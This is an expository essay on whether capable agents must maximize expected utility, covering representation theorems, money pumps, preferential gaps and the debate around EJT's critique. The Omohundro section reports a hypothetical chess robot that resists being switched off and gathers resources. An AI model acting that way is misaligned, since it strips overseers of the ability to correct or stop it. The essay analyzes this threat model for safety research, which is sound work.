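# Evidence for and against the claim that capable agents must maximize expected utility

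## What the claim says and what it would take to escape it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and decision theory. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. The premise of a coherence argument is that an agent avoids needless loss, and the conclusion is that its choices must fit this pattern. Since about 2007, some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to predict how very capable AI systems will behave, however they are built. Critics answer that some agent designs avoid needless loss without maximizing anything. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different claims, because the claim has at least three versions and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

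### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The philosopher Adam Bales introduces the theory with a small bet. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales considers a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, so someone who cares only about average winnings takes it. Most people care about other things too. Suppose the £4 is a traveller's last bus fare home. The traveller might give winning a utility of 5, losing a utility of −8 and declining a utility of 0. The bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.5, and the traveller declines. In general, for an act *a*,

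EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual state, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

Utility in this sense represents an agent's preferences, not its pleasure. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, built a theory in which preferences are basic and the utility function is derived from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

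The agent has preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving the umbrella at home might be a lottery with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. X ≻ Y, strict preference, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. An agent has an expected utility representation if some utility function, together with probabilities, gives expected values that rank the options exactly as the agent does.

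### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a representation exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For all X and Y: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Preferences line up in an order, with no cycles |
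| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one the agent prefers |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z | A good enough chance of the best option is worth some risk of the worst, and a poor enough chance is not |

People break these axioms without feeling that they have done anything odd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives a version of the best-known case, the Allais paradox, in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Most experimental subjects prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. In a separate group, most prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front of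 it, so anyone who holds both preferences violates independence. No utility function fits both. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), which is the same as 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m) and contradicts the first.

An agent violates continuity if it won't accept even a tiny risk of some outcome for the sake of a gain. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would give up the same amount to remove a 0.01% chance of that outcome as to remove a 10% chance.

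### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires that an agent facing two options prefer one of them or be indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that there are two different ways of having no preference, and that adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes them. This is a reply to the thought that completeness needs no argument, which can seem right because the agent has to do something.

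An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any small improvement or worsening of one option gives it a preference. For example, an agent that cares about money has no preference between two pots of ten dollars each, but it prefers the first if a dollar is added to it and the second if a dollar is taken from the first. If the agent has a preferential gap, its lack of preference persists when one of the options gets slightly better or worse. For example, it may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, even though it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without.

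No utility function can reproduce this pattern. Since the agent prefers neither the egg nor the album, the two would need equal utilities. The egg with a dollar has a higher utility than the egg alone, so the agent would have to prefer it to the album too, but it doesn't. An agent with even one preferential gap therefore violates completeness and has no expected utility representation. It can still act, and may pick between the egg and the album arbitrarily. An observer can't tell from one such choice whether the agent was indifferent or had a gap, and would need to see further choices with a dollar added or removed.

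Preferential gaps are the most discussed possible exception to the claim. An agent with such gaps cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, but defenders of preferential gaps say that the agent need not waste anything.

### From loss to maximization

"Waste" needs a definition that does not already assume a utility function. EJT provides one by calling a strategy dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In Arbital's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She would have done better not to trade, however she values oranges against apples. A money pump is a series of choices that leaves an agent with a sure loss of this kind, typically through trades that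 someone else offers.

The use of such losses to predict the behavior of AI seems to begin with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. The economists had started from axioms and asked readers to accept them as rational. Omohundro saw that this would not work for machines, since an AI that came about in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey anyone's axioms. In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he explained that it is a stronger argument to show what an agent loses by disobeying them. He therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. For example, an agent that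 prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro described similar vulnerabilities for choices with known odds, such as roulette, and for choices with unknown odds, such as a horse race, where a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent will accept and lose on whatever happens. He concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

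Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would examine its own structure for every possible weakness, including those nobody had yet exploited, and would have an incentive to remove each one. He contrasted this with evolution, using the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours at a time, every day for a month. Evolution removes a weakness like that only where bumpers are common. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, he added the proviso that removing a weakness must not take too many resources.

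The claim matters for AI safety because of what Omohundro derived next. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind that talk, lists tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his running example, a chess robot that maximizes expected games won will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. It will also gather matter, energy and computing power, because these help with chess and nearly everything else. The robot can develop both behaviors without its programmer putting them in. On this reasoning, a harmless-looking goal gives little protection if capable systems must become maximizers. But if some other kind of agent can be just as capable, designers may be able to build one that tolerates being shut down.

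Yudkowsky's 2017 essay brought the argument to a wider audience. It replaces the cities with pizza toppings (a person with circular tastes pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with) and presents the individual cases as glimpses of "a large family of coherence theorems". Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note that these demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers elsewhere for the proofs. He also hedges the conclusion about machines, calling expected utility the obvious interim answer to how an advanced AI would look to us, "at least approximately", if we could not see it running in circles.

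### Behaving as if

Neither the axioms nor the arguments from loss require an agent to store a utility function or multiply anything by a probability. Arbital gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving lives. If Robert saves as many lives as the money allows, an observer can describe his spending as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with very large items. Robert may never think of such a price, and may find the idea repugnant. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000, and meets none in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

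Computing expected utilities is not enough for coherence either. Suppose an agent multiplies utilities by probabilities but believes that a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance of tails. If someone offers it 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple, it calculates 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 and accepts, because 1.04 is more than 1. Whichever way the coin lands, it gives up a fifth of an apple for nothing.

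Bales considers only the weaker, as-if claim, reasoning that predicting a system's behavior requires nothing more. Omohundro thought that a self-modifying system would also need to represent its utility function explicitly, so that it could protect the function from tampering. If a researcher searched a neural network and found no stored utility function, that would be evidence against Omohundro's stronger claim, but not against the as-if claim, which concerns only the pattern of choices.

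### Three premises and three versions

Bales divides the argument into three premises. The first, exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The second, avoidance, is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly comparable to humans across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way. Together these imply that such systems satisfy the axioms and so, by the von Neumann-Morgenstern result, behave as if maximizing expected utility. The third, informativeness, is that knowing this helps us predict what the systems will do. Bales rejects all three premises, though he thinks weaker versions may survive. Separating them is useful even to someone who accepts them all, because each needs a different kind of support. Exploitability can be tested with proofs and decision trees, while avoidance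 depends on how people train, select and modify AI systems.

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once the claim is split along similar lines.

**The universal version** is that every agent without an expected utility representation takes a dominated strategy in some situation. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* comes close to this, saying that an agent "must be executing dominated strategies" if we cannot view its behavior as fitting one consistent preference ordering. A single counterexample would refute the universal version, but its designer must show that no utility function fits the agent's preferences and that the agent avoids dominated strategies in every possible series of choices, including those a clever adversary would arrange. Whether an agent avoids dominated strategies also depends on its dynamic choice rule, the rule by which it turns preferences into choices over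 a series of decisions. Two agents with the same gap between egg and album can fare differently if only one of them takes account of options it has already turned down.

**The predictive version** is that capable agents will in fact have, or approximate, an expected utility representation. Its most careful statement is probably Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, also by Yudkowsky. It argues that spending $150 on taxi rides that end where they began is a visible waste, and that strong, general optimization by the programmers, the training process or the agent itself tends to remove visible waste when that is easy to do. Because perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, it predicts only that humans will be unable to name, in advance, a large inconsistency that the agent will display.

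This version predicts what usually happens, so one counterexample does not refute it. Yudkowsky thinks it highly probable that at least some possible mind designs escape the argument. Evidence against the prediction would have to concern the processes that produce capable agents. According to Arbital, such evidence would be a kind of optimization that is strong enough to produce a highly capable agent but sure to overlook some particular incoherence, and the agent would not later correct it. An incoherence that never leaves the agent worse off would also count, since there would be no pressure to remove it.

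AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) weakens the prediction further, to a "coherence force" that may often be too weak to matter. Unless someone outside intervenes, the force changes an agent only if the agent can detect the flaw in its preferences, stands to lose enough to make the flaw a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. Researchers can check each of these conditions for a given system. But a weaker prediction is harder to refute, so a defender who claims only that agents are "approximately coherent" should say how close the approximation is and in which situations it holds.

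**The informative version** of the claim is that we can use an agent's expected utility representation to predict how it will behave. A critic can grant that every capable agent has such a representation, but argue that some utility function fits any possible behavior, so having a representation rules out no behavior. Bales holds that defenders can meet this objection only by restricting which utility functions they attribute to AI systems and giving reasons to think the restriction is accurate.

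The safety argument depends on this third version. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because its utility function counts games won. A robot that valued being switched off most would be an equally good maximizer and would not resist. Inferring resistance and resource-gathering from coherence therefore requires a reason to expect utility functions more like the first robot's than the second's. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, tries to provide one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She defends a link between coherence and "goal-directed" behavior, meaning behavior that consistently makes certain favored outcomes more likely. As AI Impacts presents her reasoning, an agent that removes its inconsistencies will probably want much the same things as before and waste less effort pursuing them. For example, a system that began by valuing a red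 ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin.

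## What the representation theorems prove

People who defend the claim often cite mathematical results, most of which are representation theorems. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains that such a theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain assumptions, expected utility maximization can represent them. Philosophers mostly use these theorems to argue about rationality. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls them the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximize expected utility, because they derive it from modest and plausible constraints. The theorems support a prediction about machines only if the machines actually satisfy those constraints.

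### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if it has an expected utility representation. In *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, Peterson divides the proof into three parts: the axioms guarantee that a utility function exists, the function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and any agent with such a function satisfies all four axioms.

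The proof measures every prize against the best and the worst. Suppose there are four prizes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, ranked from best to worst. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that the agent has such a ranking. The agent chooses between *b* for certain and a gamble that yields *a* with some probability and *d* otherwise. It takes the gamble if *a* is almost certain and keeps *b* if *d* is almost certain. Continuity guarantees a probability of *a* in between at which the agent is indifferent, and that probability becomes the utility of *b*. Suppose the indifference probability is 0.8 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*. The utilities of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are then 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

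If a lottery gives a 0.25 chance of *b* and a 0.75 chance of *c*, independence lets us replace each prize with the gamble the agent likes equally well, without changing how much it likes the lottery. Only *a* and *d* are then left, and the chance of *a* is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the chances of *b* and *c* are swapped, the chance of *a* is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of the best prize, so it prefers the lottery that favors *b*. The chance of *a* is the lottery's expected utility, and the same procedure turns any lottery over the four prizes into a single number.

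The converse is easier to prove. If an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of numbers assigned to their outcomes, then it can compare any two lotteries, and its ranking has no cycles and satisfies independence and continuity. A single preferential gap therefore rules out such a representation, because it leaves two lotteries that the agent can't compare.

The proof involves no trades or losses. An agent that violates an axiom lacks a utility function, but the theorem does not establish whether the agent is any worse off. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given.

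### Getting the probabilities from preferences

The statistician Leonard Savage did not assume that the agent is given the probabilities. His framework represents a decision as a table with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world, and an outcome in each cell. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. If the boat is seaworthy, the outcome is life on a boat without storm damage, and if it isn't, life on a boat with storm damage. Staying in the home town leads to life as usual either way. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is a utility function over outcomes and a single probability function over states that together reproduce those preferences. Roughly, this means we can infer the agent's beliefs from its bets. If it would rather win a prize if the boat is seaworthy than win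 the same prize if it isn't, it thinks the boat is more likely to be seaworthy than not.

Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences among a great many acts, some of which nobody could perform. Under the Rectangular Field Assumption, every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an act. For example, one act leads to storm damage on a boat whether or not the boat is seaworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley (2007) relaxed this requirement by adding structure to the set of prospects, and Gaifman and Liu (2018) got essentially Savage's result with only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

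In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I live on a boat" and "the boat sinks", and the agent ranks them. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Because acts are propositions, the agent has probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi thought these probabilities could not be sensibly interpreted, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that deliberation often requires them. The theorem also pins down the agent's beliefs less precisely than Savage's does. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out that the agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function, so two observers could agree about all of an agent's preferences and correctly attribute different beliefs to it.

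Cox's theorem is about belief alone. Its axioms are about degrees of plausibility. One axiom, for example, is that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. The theorem proves that degrees of belief that satisfy the axioms can be rescaled into probabilities. An agent could satisfy all of the axioms and have circular preferences, or no preferences.

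### Dutch books

The Dutch book theorems do involve loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts and that together lose it money whatever happens. An agent is open to one if and only if its credences, or degrees of belief, violate the probability axioms, as they do when it gives heads a 0.6 chance and tails a 0.7 chance. An agent conditionalizes if, on learning evidence E, it changes its credence in any claim to its old credence in that claim given E. A companion theorem shows that an agent that plans to update by any other rule is open to a Dutch book.

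For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that tomorrow's forecast will predict rain, and a 0.6 chance of rain if it does. But if the forecast does predict rain, the agent will set its credence in rain to 0.5. A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, refundable if the forecast does not predict rain. The bookmaker also makes an even bet of 5 cents with the agent, which the agent wins if the forecast predicts rain. If the forecast predicts rain, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents on the ticket and wins 5 cents on the bet. Otherwise, the agent gets its 60 cents back but loses the bet. Either way, it loses 5 cents overall.

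These theorems assume that the agent buys and sells bets at prices that match its credences and that it values money in proportion to the amount. As EJT emphasizes, they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences, so an agent whose beliefs obey the probability axioms can still have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the theorem that comes closest to what a coherence argument requires. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and a prior is the probability distribution that the agent starts with. In problems with finitely many states and options, a policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

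An example with two possible states of the world and three rules shows how the theorem works. Rule A yields 4 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, written (4,0). Rule B yields (0,4) and rule C yields (1,1). If the probability of state 1 is *p*, the expected payoffs are 4*p* for A, 4(1−*p*) for B and 1 for C. For every *p*, A or B has an expected payoff of at least 2, so C is not best under any prior. C is also dominated, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B gets an average of 2 in each state. If C yielded (3,3), no mix of A and B would dominate it, and it would be the best rule for every *p* between 1/4 and 3/4.

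In the general proof, each rule is a point on a graph, with its payoff in state 1 on one axis and its payoff in state 2 on the other. Mixing rules fills in the area between the points. A rule that nothing dominates lies on the upper right edge of this area, where a straight line can touch the area without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the odds of the two states under which the rule is best. With more states, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane.

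The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent can mix rules and values a mixture at its average. Without mixing, nothing dominates C, because A does worse than C in state 2 and B does worse in state 1. C would then be an undominated rule that is best under no prior, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

The other assumption is the payoff scale. Suppose a car is worth 4, a bicycle 1 and nothing 0. A coin toss for the car is then worth twice as much as a bicycle. An agent that likes bicycles more than that might value one at 3. It would still rank the car above the bicycle and the bicycle above nothing, but C would have payoffs (3,3) and would not be dominated. Whether 1 or 3 is right depends on how the agent ranks gambles, which is the information a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function contains. Wald's theorem therefore takes the agent's utilities as given and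 can supply only a prior. If the agent has a gap between the egg and the album, no single number is right for the album's cell in the table.

### Whether coherence theorems exist

In 2023 EJT went through the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found none that establishes the universal version of the claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey contain nothing about dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book theorems are about beliefs. Wald's theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

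EJT also examined Omohundro's attempt to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern result from the absence of vulnerabilities, and objected that it ignores completeness and continuity. Without completeness, an argument against cyclic preferences does not establish transitivity. An agent might prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a preferential gap between X and Z, in which case its preferences contain no cycle but are not transitive. For choices with known odds, Omohundro described his argument as a simpler variant of one by Green (1987). Green had assumed every axiom except independence, for which he offered "only a qualified bolstering".

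In the long discussion of the post *There are no coherence theorems*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and writes there as habryka, thought the title was plainly wrong. He argued that the cited results are real theorems and are relevant to whether agents are coherent. He wrote that by EJT's standard, one could say there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. He also doubted that the people EJT quoted believed anything so strong. He said it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms in every situation except one that never comes up.

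EJT replied that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked, and that he was disputing a weak claim: that every agent without a representation would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation, however remote. Pointing out that an agent's only flaw might never come up does not answer him, because his example is an agent that would not lose even if such a situation arose. Habryka has a point about the title, since many readers would naturally call the von Neumann-Morgenstern result a coherence theorem. But whatever the term covers, the claim about every agent would still need a theorem of the kind EJT could not find.

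Yudkowsky tried to provide a coherence theorem in the comments. For transitivity, he described charging an agent a penny for each trade around a cycle. For completeness, he proposed swapping any two goods the agent can't compare in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, since the agent has no preference that would make it object. He then added Wald's complete class theorem and said that at least one coherence theorem existed. EJT answered that the penny trades rule out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the swaps by considering what it has already turned down. The second answer depends on whether such an agent can be built and would avoid every loss, which is a question about agent design, not Wald's theorem.

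Yudkowsky also objected that EJT's reasoning would apply to a rock, which has no preferences and so escapes the theorem without refuting it. He asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. EJT replied that a rock is the wrong comparison, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He then showed where Wald's proof fails for an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse A− but has a gap between each of these and B. This agent's preferences are incomplete, so no real-valued utility function can represent them. Its policy therefore does not correspond to a point on the graph, and there is no line through that point from which to read off a prior. This explains why the proof does not apply to such an agent, but it does not show that the agent would be any good at pursuing its goals.

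Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so an agent that behaves consistently because it remembers its past choices has complete preferences as far as the theorems are concerned. EJT replied that we can't predict anything until we say what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Once we specify the objects of preference, we can detect a preferential gap from behavior alone.

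### Two attempts to find the missing theorem

In *Let's look for coherence theorems*, published a few months after EJT's post, Valdes (2023) turned the informal claim into a precise conjecture about games and disproved it. In these games, a single player makes a series of moves without knowing some fact about the world, and the possible outcomes have at least a partial order of preference. According to the conjecture, every strategy either maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the order, or is dominated by another strategy.

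In the counterexample, the hidden fact is an integer. The player can pass and get a neutral outcome, or play and pick an integer by pressing an "increment" button any number of times before stopping. A player who picks the hidden integer loses, and one who picks any other integer wins. No strategy dominates passing, because every pick loses in one possible state. Yet passing never maximizes expected utility. Suppose winning is better than passing by *w* and losing is worse by *l*. If an integer has probability *p* of being the hidden one, the expected utility of picking it exceeds that of passing by *w* − (*w* + *l*)*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is small enough. If losing is 999,999 times as bad as winning is good, the player needs an integer with a probability below one in a million. At most a million integers can have a probability of one in a million or more, so there are always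 infinitely many suitable picks.

One reader objected that a player who passes gives up free money, since the odds of winning can be as good as the player likes. Valdes replied that calling the odds good assumes the probabilities that the theorem was meant to derive. The counterexample needs infinitely many integers, which limits what it shows about real machines. It also concerns only one strategy in one game, and an agent that passes in this game might be wasteful in others. Valdes did not know whether the conjecture holds when the number of turns has a fixed limit, but thought that it follows from the complete class theorem for games with only one meaningful turn. That can be right only if there are finitely many options and states, since a player who names an integer in a single move faces the same problem.

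John Wentworth and David Lorell took the opposite approach and proved a positive result for a much simpler setting. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the world moves from state to state in discrete steps, and the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The agent sees the whole state and chooses its action based only on that state and the time. Only the state at a final time T has value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

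Their example is a policy of always staying put in a world where every state is reachable from every other. Imagine a robot that can move between a red, a green and a blue room. If it starts in the red room it ends there, so for its policy to be optimal, red must be at least as good as green and blue. If it starts in the green room it stays there too, so green must be at least as good as red and blue, and likewise for blue. The three rooms must therefore have the same value. In general, the best value that the agent can reach from state S at time *t* is

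V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1]

where S′ ranges over the states one step away. Suppose A and B are both within reach from two different places, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. The policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal values, and then the final states to which they lead must have equal values as well. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only uniform values are left. If it does not, Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal.

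The theorem needs no traders or money pumps, and it extends to policies that are only approximately optimal, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If rewards along the way are allowed, any policy is optimal for some rewards. In the discussion of the theorem, Steven Byrnes pointed out that it is also trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state, since the agent may have wanted the end state it reached. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct and stressed that the agent has to observe the whole state. Uncertainty about the current state, which nearly every real agent has, "completely destroys the proof", according to the post itself.

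Another commenter objected that the theorem begins with values for outcomes, though the hard part is deriving values from preferences. For example, if the robot has preferential gaps between all three rooms, it loses nothing by staying put, because it never ends up in a room it likes less than one it could have reached. The theorem shows that no non-uniform values make the robot's policy optimal, but concluding that the policy is wasteful requires assuming that the robot's preferences assign such values.

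### Dropping an axiom

Mathematicians and economists have also studied what remains of the von Neumann-Morgenstern representation when one axiom is missing. Robert Aumann worked on preferences without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that gives X a higher expected value than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. It no longer works in reverse, because the function also ranks options between which the agent has no preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later obtained a two-way result by using a set of utility functions. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, then

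X ≽ Y if and only if every utility function in the set gives X at least as high an expected value as Y.

The egg and the album fit this pattern. Suppose the set contains two functions. One gives the egg 10, the egg with a dollar 10.1 and the album 5. The other gives the egg 5, the egg with a dollar 5.1 and the album 10. Both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, so the agent prefers it. But one ranks the album below the egg, with or without the dollar, and the other ranks it above, so the agent has a gap there. Economists have used such sets to describe coalitions, with one utility function for each member.

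An agent of this kind could choose one function from the set and maximize it from then on without ever having to act against a strict preference. One commenter on EJT's post thought this made the distinction between the two kinds of agent rather shallow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness, and most decision theorists ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning roughly that one could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. But the fact that an agent could fill its gaps is no reason to expect that it will. Until it does, it may take the egg one day and the album another, while a maximizer that used only the first function would take the egg every time.

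Without continuity, a list of utilities in order of priority, called lexicographic utilities, replaces the single utility function. The agent compares expected values on the first utility and uses the second only to break a tie. *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* states and proves results without continuity, for preferences that are still complete. The AI that Bales imagined would put the probability of infinite suffering first and everything else second. Valdes's player who passes can also have lexicographic preferences. If every integer has some chance of being the hidden one, a player who cares first about not losing and only then about winning should never play.

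An agent that violates continuity would probably still act almost always as a maximizer of the first utility function in its list, because almost any two real actions differ at least slightly in the probability of the outcome that takes priority. Incomplete preferences allow more departures from maximization, since the utility functions in the agent's set may disagree about a large share of its choices. A commenter on EJT's post suggested that an agent that violates both axioms might have a set of such lists. The commenter said this would amount to a coherence theorem with a broader notion of expected utility, but did not know whether the theorem is true.

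Someone who cites one of these theorems against a proposed agent design therefore has to explain why the agent would satisfy the axioms. No theorem can establish whether a real system does, and observation can establish it only in part. The axioms cover infinitely many lotteries, but a tester sees only finitely many choices, which can reveal cyclic preferences but can't establish that the agent ranks every lottery. The most common reason for expecting the axioms to hold is that an agent that violates them can be led, one trade at a time, into a sure loss.

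## Money-pump arguments and their assumptions

A money-pump argument is a thought experiment about an agent that violates an axiom. Whether the agent ends up with a sure loss depends on its preferences, how it chooses, what the offers are, and how much it knows about the coming offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives such an argument, or something close to one, for each of the four axioms and lists the principles that each argument needs.

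### A cycle and three pence

One of Gustafsson's examples is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three. Her preferences form a cycle: one lump over two, two over three, and three over one.

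Suppose a few pence either way never change these preferences. She has a one-lump cup. A seller offers to swap it for a three-lump cup for a penny, and she accepts. She then pays a second penny to swap three lumps for two, and a third to swap two for one. She now has the cup she started with and three pence less. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same scheme with three unnamed goods, but warns that this form of the argument has a serious flaw.

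The flaw is that the drinker treats each swap as if it were the only one. If she knows which offers are coming, she can use backward induction, working out her last choice first and reasoning back from it. At the third offer, she would pay to go from two lumps to one. If she accepted the second offer, she would therefore finish with one lump and three pence less, whereas refusing it would let her keep three lumps, which she prefers. So she will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she can accept the first and pay a penny for a cup she likes better than her old one.

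Gustafsson concludes that the standard money pump is unconvincing. He also insists that the victim must know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily mean your preferences are irrational.

### Pumps for agents with foresight

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against a buyer who uses backward induction. The seller repeats any offer the buyer refuses, up to a total of three offers. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) retells it with an ice-cream seller and explains that refusing the first trade no longer protects the buyer because she might accept a later one.

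The coffee drinker can no longer stop at three lumps. If she refuses to go from three lumps to two, the seller repeats the offer, and since it is now the last one, she accepts. Her second decision is therefore between finishing with two lumps and finishing with one, and she prefers one. If she refuses the first offer, similar reasoning shows that she will finish with two lumps. So she accepts all three swaps and loses three pence, even though she foresaw the whole series.

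This pump has a weak point too. The drinker has to predict what she would do after making a mistake, and to trust that she would choose rationally from then on. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, consider that assumption implausible. They designed a series in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series:

1. The seller asks for a penny to go away. If the drinker pays, she keeps her one-lump cup.
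2. If she doesn't pay, the seller offers a free swap for two lumps. If she accepts, the series ends.
3. If she refuses, the seller offers a free swap for three lumps.

At the last offer she would take three lumps, so at the second offer she is choosing between two lumps and three, and she takes two. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between two lumps and one lump with a penny less, and she pays the penny. She could have kept both the one-lump cup and the penny by refusing every offer. Gustafsson extends the series so that the victim pays more than a million dollars at the start.

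These arguments do not establish transitivity in full. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. A drinker who cares only about taste may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. Her preferences are intransitive but contain no such cycle.

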